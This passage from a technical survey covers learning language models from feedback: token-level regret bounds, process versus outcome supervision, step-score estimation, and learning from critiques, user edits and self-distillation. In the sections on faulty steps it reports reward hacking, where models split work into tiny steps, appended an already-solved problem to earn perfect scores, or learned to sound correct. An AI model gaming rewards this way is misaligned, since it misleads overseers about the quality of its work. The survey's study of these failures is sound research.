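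For linear rewards, the resulting algorithm adds OFUL's uncertainty bonus at every token and has regret of order cL√(dT ln T), where c relates the learner's uncertainty about partial responses to its uncertainty about complete ones. With c = 1, L = 500 and d = 4,096, this rate is vacuous for about the first 24 billion rounds. The rate may also be too low, because the algorithm's confidence region is about as wide as OFUL's. With a region that wide, the usual proof would give d in place of √d.

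If the prompt is fixed but rewards are not linear, an algorithm can achieve regret of order VLT^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3), where V is the number of tokens, L the number of positions and T the number of rounds. The algorithm tries every token at the first position many times, keeps the best and moves on to the next position. With 50,000 tokens and 500 positions, the bound is vacuous for about 10^24 rounds. With a shortlist of 15 tokens and 30 positions, it is vacuous for about 2 billion rounds. During the search, users would receive fragments, because the algorithm ends the text right after the token it is testing.

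Counterexamples to the assumption are easy to find. "Never mix bleach with" and "Always mix bleach with" are both harmless fragments, and the second could still end in "water". If the next word is "ammonia", the first becomes a warning and the second becomes dangerous advice, so a shared token turns a small difference into a very large one. Shin and colleagues also describe a weaker assumption, under which the gap must not widen after k shared tokens. Under this assumption, the learner has to compare all V^k continuations at every step, which is 2.5 billion for k = 2.

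The linear result also requires that the first token to depart from the best response change the value of the text so far by at most order 1/√T, or about 0.001 when T is a million rounds.

The researchers tested the main assumption on two public question-answering datasets. On average, the embeddings of two texts were closer together when the texts shared more final tokens. But the theorem needs the inequality to hold for every pair, and the experiment measured distances between embeddings instead of differences in human ratings. A few reversals like the one about bleach would hardly affect the average, although they might account for most of the harm.

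### Restarting from a partial response

A learner that works with text can keep the beginning of a response and resample only the rest. This can greatly reduce the number of attempts if the learner can recognise correct steps. For example, if a response has ten steps and the reference model gets each one right in one attempt out of ten, the learner needs about 100 attempts at single steps instead of about 10^10 complete samples.

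Foster and colleagues, who proposed SpannerSampling, use such restarts to replace the coverage coefficient of complete responses with a token-level one. The token-level coefficient is the largest ratio of the target policy's probability for the next token to the reference model's, after the same preceding text. If the target policy always gives a certain token and the reference model gives it half the time, the ratio is 2. If the ratio is 2 at each of 500 tokens, the ratio for the complete response is 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150.

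Their algorithm works backwards from the last position. At each position it learns how promising partial responses are and stores a small set of informative ones to restart from. It still receives scores only for complete responses. The number of samples is polynomial in the token-level coefficient. As with SpannerSampling, the number of scored responses doesn't depend on coverage, so the algorithm saves computation rather than ratings. The exponents are much larger than SpannerSampling's, and the researchers call the result a proof of concept.

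The theorem also requires that, at every position, the optimal policy equal the reference model's next-token probabilities multiplied by exp(⟨θ, φ⟩/β), where φ is a known embedding of the text so far, including the new token. Linear rewards do not guarantee this condition, because the right weight for a token depends on all the ways the response could continue. A combination lock with pass/fail feedback cannot meet the condition with a small embedding and moderate weights. If it could, the theorem would imply that a learner could open the lock with few scored attempts, which is impossible.

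In training, it is easy to restart from an earlier state, but this isn't possible in a conversation with a real user or after an agent has deleted a file.

### Process and outcome supervision

In work on mathematical reasoning, process supervision means feedback on each step, and outcome supervision means feedback on the final result. A process reward model predicts whether each step of a solution is correct.

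*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) is the best-known early comparison of scoring individual steps (process supervision) with scoring only final answers (outcome supervision). Human raters marked the steps of model-written solutions, and a reward model learned to predict their marks. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that the process-supervised model solved 78% of test questions from a set of competition problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%.

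A smaller experiment in the 2023 paper held the solutions fixed and varied only the labels, using a large reward model in place of human raters. Step labels gave better results than final-answer checks at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. This was partly because final-answer checks accept false positives, which are wrong solutions with the right answer. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. Outcome supervision improved when the large reward model scored whole solutions instead of the final-answer checks, but it still did worse than step labels.

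These experiments show that step labels helped the methods of the time, but not that outcome labels lack the necessary information. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies a learner that has a fixed set of responses and only their total scores. The learner fits a score for every step so that the step scores in each response add up to its total. The obvious danger is that errors in the step scores cancel. If the fitted model overrates one step by 0.3 and underrates the next by 0.3, the total is right, but the prediction is wrong for a response that combines the first step with a different ending.

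They prove that such errors can't stay hidden when many different beginnings and endings pass through the same intermediate state, because the data then include other combinations. The number of responses needed is of order

H³ × coverage × ln(N/δ)/ε²,

where H is the number of steps, N the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed probability of failure. Coverage here means the largest ratio between the new policy's probability of a particular step in a particular state and the old policy's. The factor H³ is 1,000 for ten steps and 125 million for 500 tokens.

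This coverage is hard to get for language models. A robot can reach the same position by many routes, but if the state is everything written so far, each state can be reached in only one way. Jia and colleagues note that the coefficient then essentially reduces to the one for complete sequences, which can be exponentially larger. Even then, step scores have no great statistical advantage, because both kinds of data need good coverage.

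*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to a learner that explores. If coverability is small, learning from final scores takes only about H times as many rounds as learning from step scores. The learner has to estimate rewards and future values together, because fitting a reward model first and exploring afterwards can keep it from ever collecting the data it needs.

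When coverability is large, learning from only the total score can take far more rounds than learning from a score for each step. The same paper constructs a two-step problem with rewards that depend on a d-dimensional embedding. With a score for each step, about d²/ε² rounds are enough, or 250,000 for d = 50 and ε = 0.1. With only the total, every learner needs a number of rounds exponential in d. This can happen if the first step's score rises steadily towards the best response while the second step's falls at the same rate, so that their sum is flat except near a hidden peak, like the output of a single ReLU unit. Coverability for free text can be as large as K or N, so the theory doesn't settle whether final scores are enough for a language model.

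### Who supplies the step scores

Human experts give the most trustworthy scores, but *MM-PRM* (2025) describes expert scoring as costly, slow and hard to scale. A common substitute is Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Some methods use a tree search to decide which steps to continue from.

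Such scores are computed from outcomes, so they don't add outside information as human marks do. If the model finishes a solution correctly only 1% of the time after a valid step, there is an 85% chance that all 16 continuations fail and the step gets a score of 0. On the combination lock, a random continuation has only a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of success even when the first 498 of 500 symbols are right. A wrong step can also score well if the model often corrects the mistake later.

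Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the estimated chance of success after each step can favour the wrong policy, and that rewarding the change in that chance avoids this if the estimates are exact. Suppose one solution has chances of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 after its three steps, and another has 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The first has the larger sum, 2.4 against 2.0, although the second is certain to be right. The changes add up to the final value minus the starting value, so rewarding them ranks the second solution higher.

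A model can also learn to judge steps without step labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a model check each step of a solution and then predict whether the final answer was right, and they rewarded only the prediction. The model, which had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 3,200 solutions, performed strongly on a test of finding faulty steps. This fits the theoretical result that outcomes can contain enough information to judge steps.

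### Faulty steps that look correct

Like any reward model, a learned step scorer can score incorrect steps too highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the scorer rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

Small scoring errors compound over a long solution. Suppose the learner resamples each step until the scorer accepts it, and the scorer accepts all valid steps and 5% of invalid ones. If the model writes a valid step 10% of the time, only 69% of accepted steps are valid, and a ten-step solution is entirely valid about 2% of the time. If the model writes a valid step 90% of the time, a ten-step solution is entirely valid about 95% of the time. An imperfect scorer is therefore least reliable when the base model is weak, which is also when the learner most needs help with exploration.

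Averaging or summing step scores creates further problems. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained models on a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score, and the models learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with three valid steps and one invalid step has an average of 0.75. Splitting each valid step into ten raises the average to 0.97 without changing the answer. Summing log-probabilities instead favours solutions with fewer steps. Ten steps, each scored as 95% likely to be correct, add up to −0.51, while a single such step has −0.05. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports both behaviours, with no gain in accuracy.

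In another case from *ScalePRM*, models learned to append a different problem that they had already solved. The reward model graded the appended problem and gave perfect scores, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Once answers had to follow format rules, reinforcement learning on the reward model's judgements did better on competition mathematics than training on the true answers. Learned scores can work well, but only after developers have found and closed such loopholes.

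*Stop Summation* (2025) found that adding up step scores made a model write more "thinking" steps and fewer attempts at a solution. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed at step 365. The paper proposes judging a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum. This rule also suits harm better, since nineteen harmless instructions don't make up for one dangerous instruction. But a minimum is not additive, so the semi-bandit bounds no longer apply.

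Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a step is usually either right or wrong. *FindTheFlaws* describes it as an open question whether process supervision carries over to medicine or law. In medical advice, a true sentence can still cause harm because of what the model leaves out.

A trustworthy check of the final answer is harder to fool than step scores, and *VeriGate* (2026) treats the main problem as how to add step scores without losing that reliability. One solution is to count step scores only when the final answer is correct, so that good-looking steps can't earn a reward for a wrong answer. But if every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, the step scores have no effect and the learner gets only pass/fail feedback.

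## Critiques and corrections as feedback

A learner that sees only scores gets no help with responses it never samples. Supervisors can provide that help in words, by pointing out where a response goes wrong, explaining why, or writing a better one. On the combination lock, such feedback can reduce the search from about 10^2349 attempts to one. For ordinary text, the reduction is smaller and depends on what the supervisor knows.

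### What each kind of feedback rules out

The lock's combination has 500 symbols, each with 50,000 possible values. A score for a failed attempt rules out only that combination. A preference between two failed attempts rules out nothing, because the rater has no reason to prefer either and picks at random.

Locating the error rules out far more combinations. If the judge marks the first symbol as wrong, the learner can rule out every combination that begins with it, or one in 50,000. An explanation can narrow the search further. If the symbols are numbered and the judge also says whether the wrong one is too high or too low, the learner can halve the remaining range with each attempt. If the judge names the right symbol, the learner needs to fail at most once per position, and a complete corrected combination ends the search after a single failure.

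| Feedback after a failed attempt | Most failures before the lock opens |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | about 10^2349 |
| Position of the first wrong symbol | about 25 million |
| The same, with "too high" or "too low" | 7,500 |
| Position of the first wrong symbol and the right one | 500 |
| The complete correct combination | 1 |

A message's length is a poor guide to its value. The position of the first error can carry up to 9 bits, but it rarely adds anything new, because the first error is nearly always where the learner is already searching. Specifying the combination takes about 7,800 bits, so fewer than a thousand such messages would be enough only if each carried close to 9 bits of new information.

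### The transfer eluder dimension

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) turns this ordering into a general theory. The learner receives text feedback on each response but never its reward. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which describes the task in enough detail to determine the reward of every response. A verifier compares a hypothesis with the feedback and returns a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means the two are consistent.

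The ordinary eluder dimension counts how often a new response can surprise a learner that knows the scores of all earlier ones. The transfer eluder dimension instead assumes the learner knows the feedback on those earlier responses. A new response is a surprise at accuracy ε if two hypotheses differ by more than ε on its reward, even though one of them fits, with a total excess loss of at most ε², the feedback that the other would have produced on the earlier responses. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of such surprises at accuracy ε or any coarser accuracy.

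For a hidden chain of L reasoning steps with V options each, the dimension is at most of order V^L with pass/fail feedback, VL if the feedback locates the first wrong step, and L if it also corrects that step. It is constant if the feedback gives a complete solution. Finding a hidden string of L zeros and ones can take 2^L attempts with pass/fail feedback, but one attempt is enough if a judge marks every digit, because the learner can flip the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues also prove that if feedback separates the hypotheses at least as well as their rewards do, learning from it is no harder than learning from scores, as measured by this dimension.

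Their algorithm, HELiX, works as follows in each round:

1. It discards the hypotheses that fit the past feedback clearly worse than the best one does.
2. If some response is optimal under every remaining hypothesis, it gives that response.
3. Otherwise it gives the response with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis.

For N hypotheses, regret is of order T^(3/4) × (ln N)^(1/4) × √dimension, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent of T falls to 1/2 if the verifier's loss is a squared error. The general bound is loose for the lock. With complete corrections, it is vacuous for about 5,400 rounds, although a simple learner fails at most once. If the feedback corrects only the first mistake, the bound is vacuous for about 1.4 billion rounds, while a simple learner fails at most 500 times.

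A problem can also have a large dimension without being hard. If the feedback identifies the best response but gives no information about rewards, the dimension can be unlimited, yet HELiX's second step solves the problem immediately.

The guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is in the set, that the learner can work out any response's reward under any hypothesis, and that the feedback is unbiased. Unbiased here means that the true hypothesis has the lowest expected verifier loss. Occasional mistakes therefore do no lasting damage, but a systematic error of size Δ adds regret of order √Δ in every round. With Δ = 0.01, that is about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants.

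Xu and colleagues tested an approximate version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Battleship and Minesweeper. This version sampled several hypotheses per move and earned more reward than the same model reasoning once per move, though it used more model calls. They caution that current models may not propose hypotheses that are both varied and faithful to the evidence.

### Corrections when many texts are acceptable

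In classification, revealing the correct label is full-information feedback, because every other label is then known to be wrong.

A corrected text reveals less, because other texts may be just as good. Suppose a prompt has a million equally good answers, and the supervisor writes one of them at random. If the learner treated every other text as harmful, a faultless policy would appear harmful in all but about one round in a million, and the learner could hardly distinguish that policy from one that always does harm. A truthful correction shows that one response is acceptable and probably better than the learner's own, but it does not show how harmful the other texts are.

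*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies a writing assistant whose users edit its drafts. The loss for a draft is the amount of editing. Each edit provides a text to imitate, a preference for the edited version over the draft, and a score.

Their theory compares the model with an ideal policy, the optimum of a KL-penalised objective. It assumes that the rate at which users change draft y into y′, divided by the rate at which they change y′ into y, equals the ratio of the ideal policy's probabilities for y′ and y. It also assumes that users turn any draft into the best response with probability at least γ, and that prompts come from one fixed distribution. Editing then reduces the distance between the distribution of responses and the ideal policy by a factor of 1 − γ. With N policies, an algorithm that repeatedly imitates the edited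 versions of its own drafts has regret of order √(T ln(NT)) over T rounds, apart from further factors, and this bound does not depend on the number of possible responses.

Those further factors are large. Even with the cost scale set to 1, the rate for 2^208 policies is vacuous for about the first 100 million rounds when γ = 0.5, and for several trillion when γ = 0.01. The second assumption is also doubtful for long texts, because the best response is one particular text, and a user who chooses at random between two equally good wordings in 100 places produces any given version with probability 2^−100. The assumption is more plausible for short answers or drafts that need only a small repair.

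In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote summaries and emails, and a 32-billion-parameter model simulated a user with hidden style preferences. In training, a thorough user corrected every departure from these preferences, while a partial user corrected only some. All the tests used the thorough user. The table shows the average edit distance relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

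| Training method | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choice among the three trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

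Imitation helped much less when the edits were partial, as the theory predicts. The bandit algorithm in the last row was never the best method, but it avoided the large failures of the individual methods. Because a larger model wrote the edits, the smaller model may have learned some of the larger one's general writing ability along with the hidden preferences, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

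### Self-distillation from feedback

A model can also act as its own teacher by learning from the answers it writes after reading feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) presents a method that trains a model to produce such answers on its first attempt. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) adds written critiques to reinforcement learning, and the model learns from its revised answers.

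Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid writing a second answer. Their method, SDPO, has three steps:

1. The model attempts a programming problem, and a test program returns feedback, such as an error message.
2. The same model reads the problem and the feedback, and recalculates the probability of each token in its original attempt.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards these new ones.

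In one example, the model wrote code that lists the numbers up to n, and the feedback asked it to leave out n. The recalculated probabilities fell mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the list, so one comment provided a separate training signal for each token.

On 131 recent contest problems, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO on pass/fail scores, and 48.8% after training with SDPO. Both methods relied on the same test program, but only SDPO used its error messages. When SDPO's feedback consisted only of the model's own successful attempts, which pass/fail scores are enough to identify, accuracy after 60 training steps was 42.6%. Adding the error messages raised it to 48.3%.

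SDPO can also make better use of the same information. On science questions and tool-use tasks without error messages, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

The model criticised itself in these experiments, so no stronger critic added knowledge. Its skill as a critic still mattered, since SDPO did worse than GRPO with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Improving the critic during training mattered less. The best accuracy was 48.8% with a critic frozen at the start and 50.6% with one that slowly improved with the student.

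Error messages are most useful before the first success, when pass/fail scores provide no signal. On very hard problems, which the untrained model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of solving them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that copying a better teacher can make a model worse. Suppose a model gives an excellent response (reward 1) 5% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 75% of the time and a bad one (0) the other 20%. The teacher is the same model after reading feedback, and it gives these responses 60%, 0.1% and 39.9% of the time. Its average reward is 0.60, compared with 0.425 for the student, which is the model without feedback. SDPO's basic objective compares logarithms of probabilities,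 so the teacher's near-zero probability for the mediocre response dominates the update. Moving the student one tenth of the way towards the teacher on the log scale raises the probability of the bad response to 32% and lowers the average reward to 0.387. Averaging the probabilities themselves, with a weight of one tenth on the teacher, raises the average reward to 0.443.

Agrawal and colleagues propose DistIL, a method whose objective moves the student in this second way and accounts for how early tokens affect later disagreements with the teacher. They trained models on 738 mathematics problems so hard that GRPO had no correct attempts to learn from and left the models unchanged. DistIL's teacher could read the correct solutions. On a separate competition test, DistIL raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 50.3% to 55.3%, while direct imitation of the solutions lowered it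 to 43.1%. The solutions provided information that scores could not, but whether accuracy improved depended on how training used that information.

DistIL also has a regret guarantee, but its regret is relative to the teacher, which is the model after it has read the feedback. The guarantee doesn't limit the teacher's own harm.

### Supervisors who can judge but not write

Supervisors need more knowledge to give more informative feedback. A reader may recognise that medical advice is dangerous without knowing the right treatment, and can then reject the advice but not correct it. As models take on tasks that their supervisors could not do themselves, supervisors may become unable to write corrections even though they can still judge some results.

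Almost anyone can correct a harmful response by falling back on a polite refusal, but a model that learns from refusals becomes less helpful.

Corrections can also be wrong. Suppose a supervisor corrects all 500 symbols of the lock and gets each one wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, a complete correction is right only 0.7% of the time, but a majority vote on each symbol across five corrections gets the whole sequence right at least 99.5% of the time. If the supervisor makes the same mistake every time, voting doesn't help, and a learner that trusts the corrections never opens the lock.

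A wrong correction can do more damage than a wrong score. An inflated score matters only if the learner samples that response or a similar one, whereas a wrong correction can teach the learner a harmful response that it would never have sampled.

Persuasive errors are especially troublesome because they are systematic. In the setting of Misra and colleagues, an unedited draft has zero cost, so if users never notice a certain kind of fluent falsehood, the learner can repeat it every time without incurring regret. Convincing but false critiques cause a similar problem for HELiX, whose guarantee requires unbiased feedback, and for self-distillation, which assumes that reading the feedback improves the model on average.

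### When a correction counts as full information

A correction can serve as full information if the comparator is the supervisor. Suppose that in every round the supervisor writes an independent answer to the prompt, without regard to the model's response, and that one of N candidate policies has exactly the supervisor's probabilities. The learner samples from a weighted mixture of the candidates, then multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to the supervisor's answer. A short derivation from standard inequalities, not a published theorem about language models, bounds the regret:

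1. The matching candidate starts with a weight of 1/N, so the KL divergences of the supervisor's policy from the learner's mixtures add up to at most ln N on average.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, the learner's expected harm in a round exceeds the supervisor's by at most √(KL/2).
3. Adding up T rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives expected regret of at most √(T ln N / 2).

This is Hedge's full-information bound, about 8,500 over a million rounds with N = 2^208 candidates. It requires no exploration and holds for any sequence of prompts. If the supervisor always gives the same answer to a given prompt, the limit is ln N, about 144, regardless of the number of rounds.

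Total harm includes the supervisor's own harm as well as this regret, and the candidates must match the supervisor closely. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, enough to make the bound vacuous. Edits of the model's own drafts do not qualify directly because they depend on the draft, so using them requires further assumptions like those of Misra and colleagues.

Writing an answer also takes longer than scoring one. If supervisors correct a random fraction x of the responses, the bound becomes √(T ln N / (2x)). Scoring every response and running EXP3 on the N candidate policies gives √(2NT ln N). The two bounds are equal when x = 1/(4N). With ten candidates, correcting one response in 40 therefore gives the same bound as scoring all of them, so correcting is the better use of time if a correction takes less than 40 times as long as a score. With 1,000 candidates,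 the threshold rises to 4,000 times. This calculation assumes that supervisors choose the responses at random. If they correct only the errors they notice, the bound does not cover the errors they miss.
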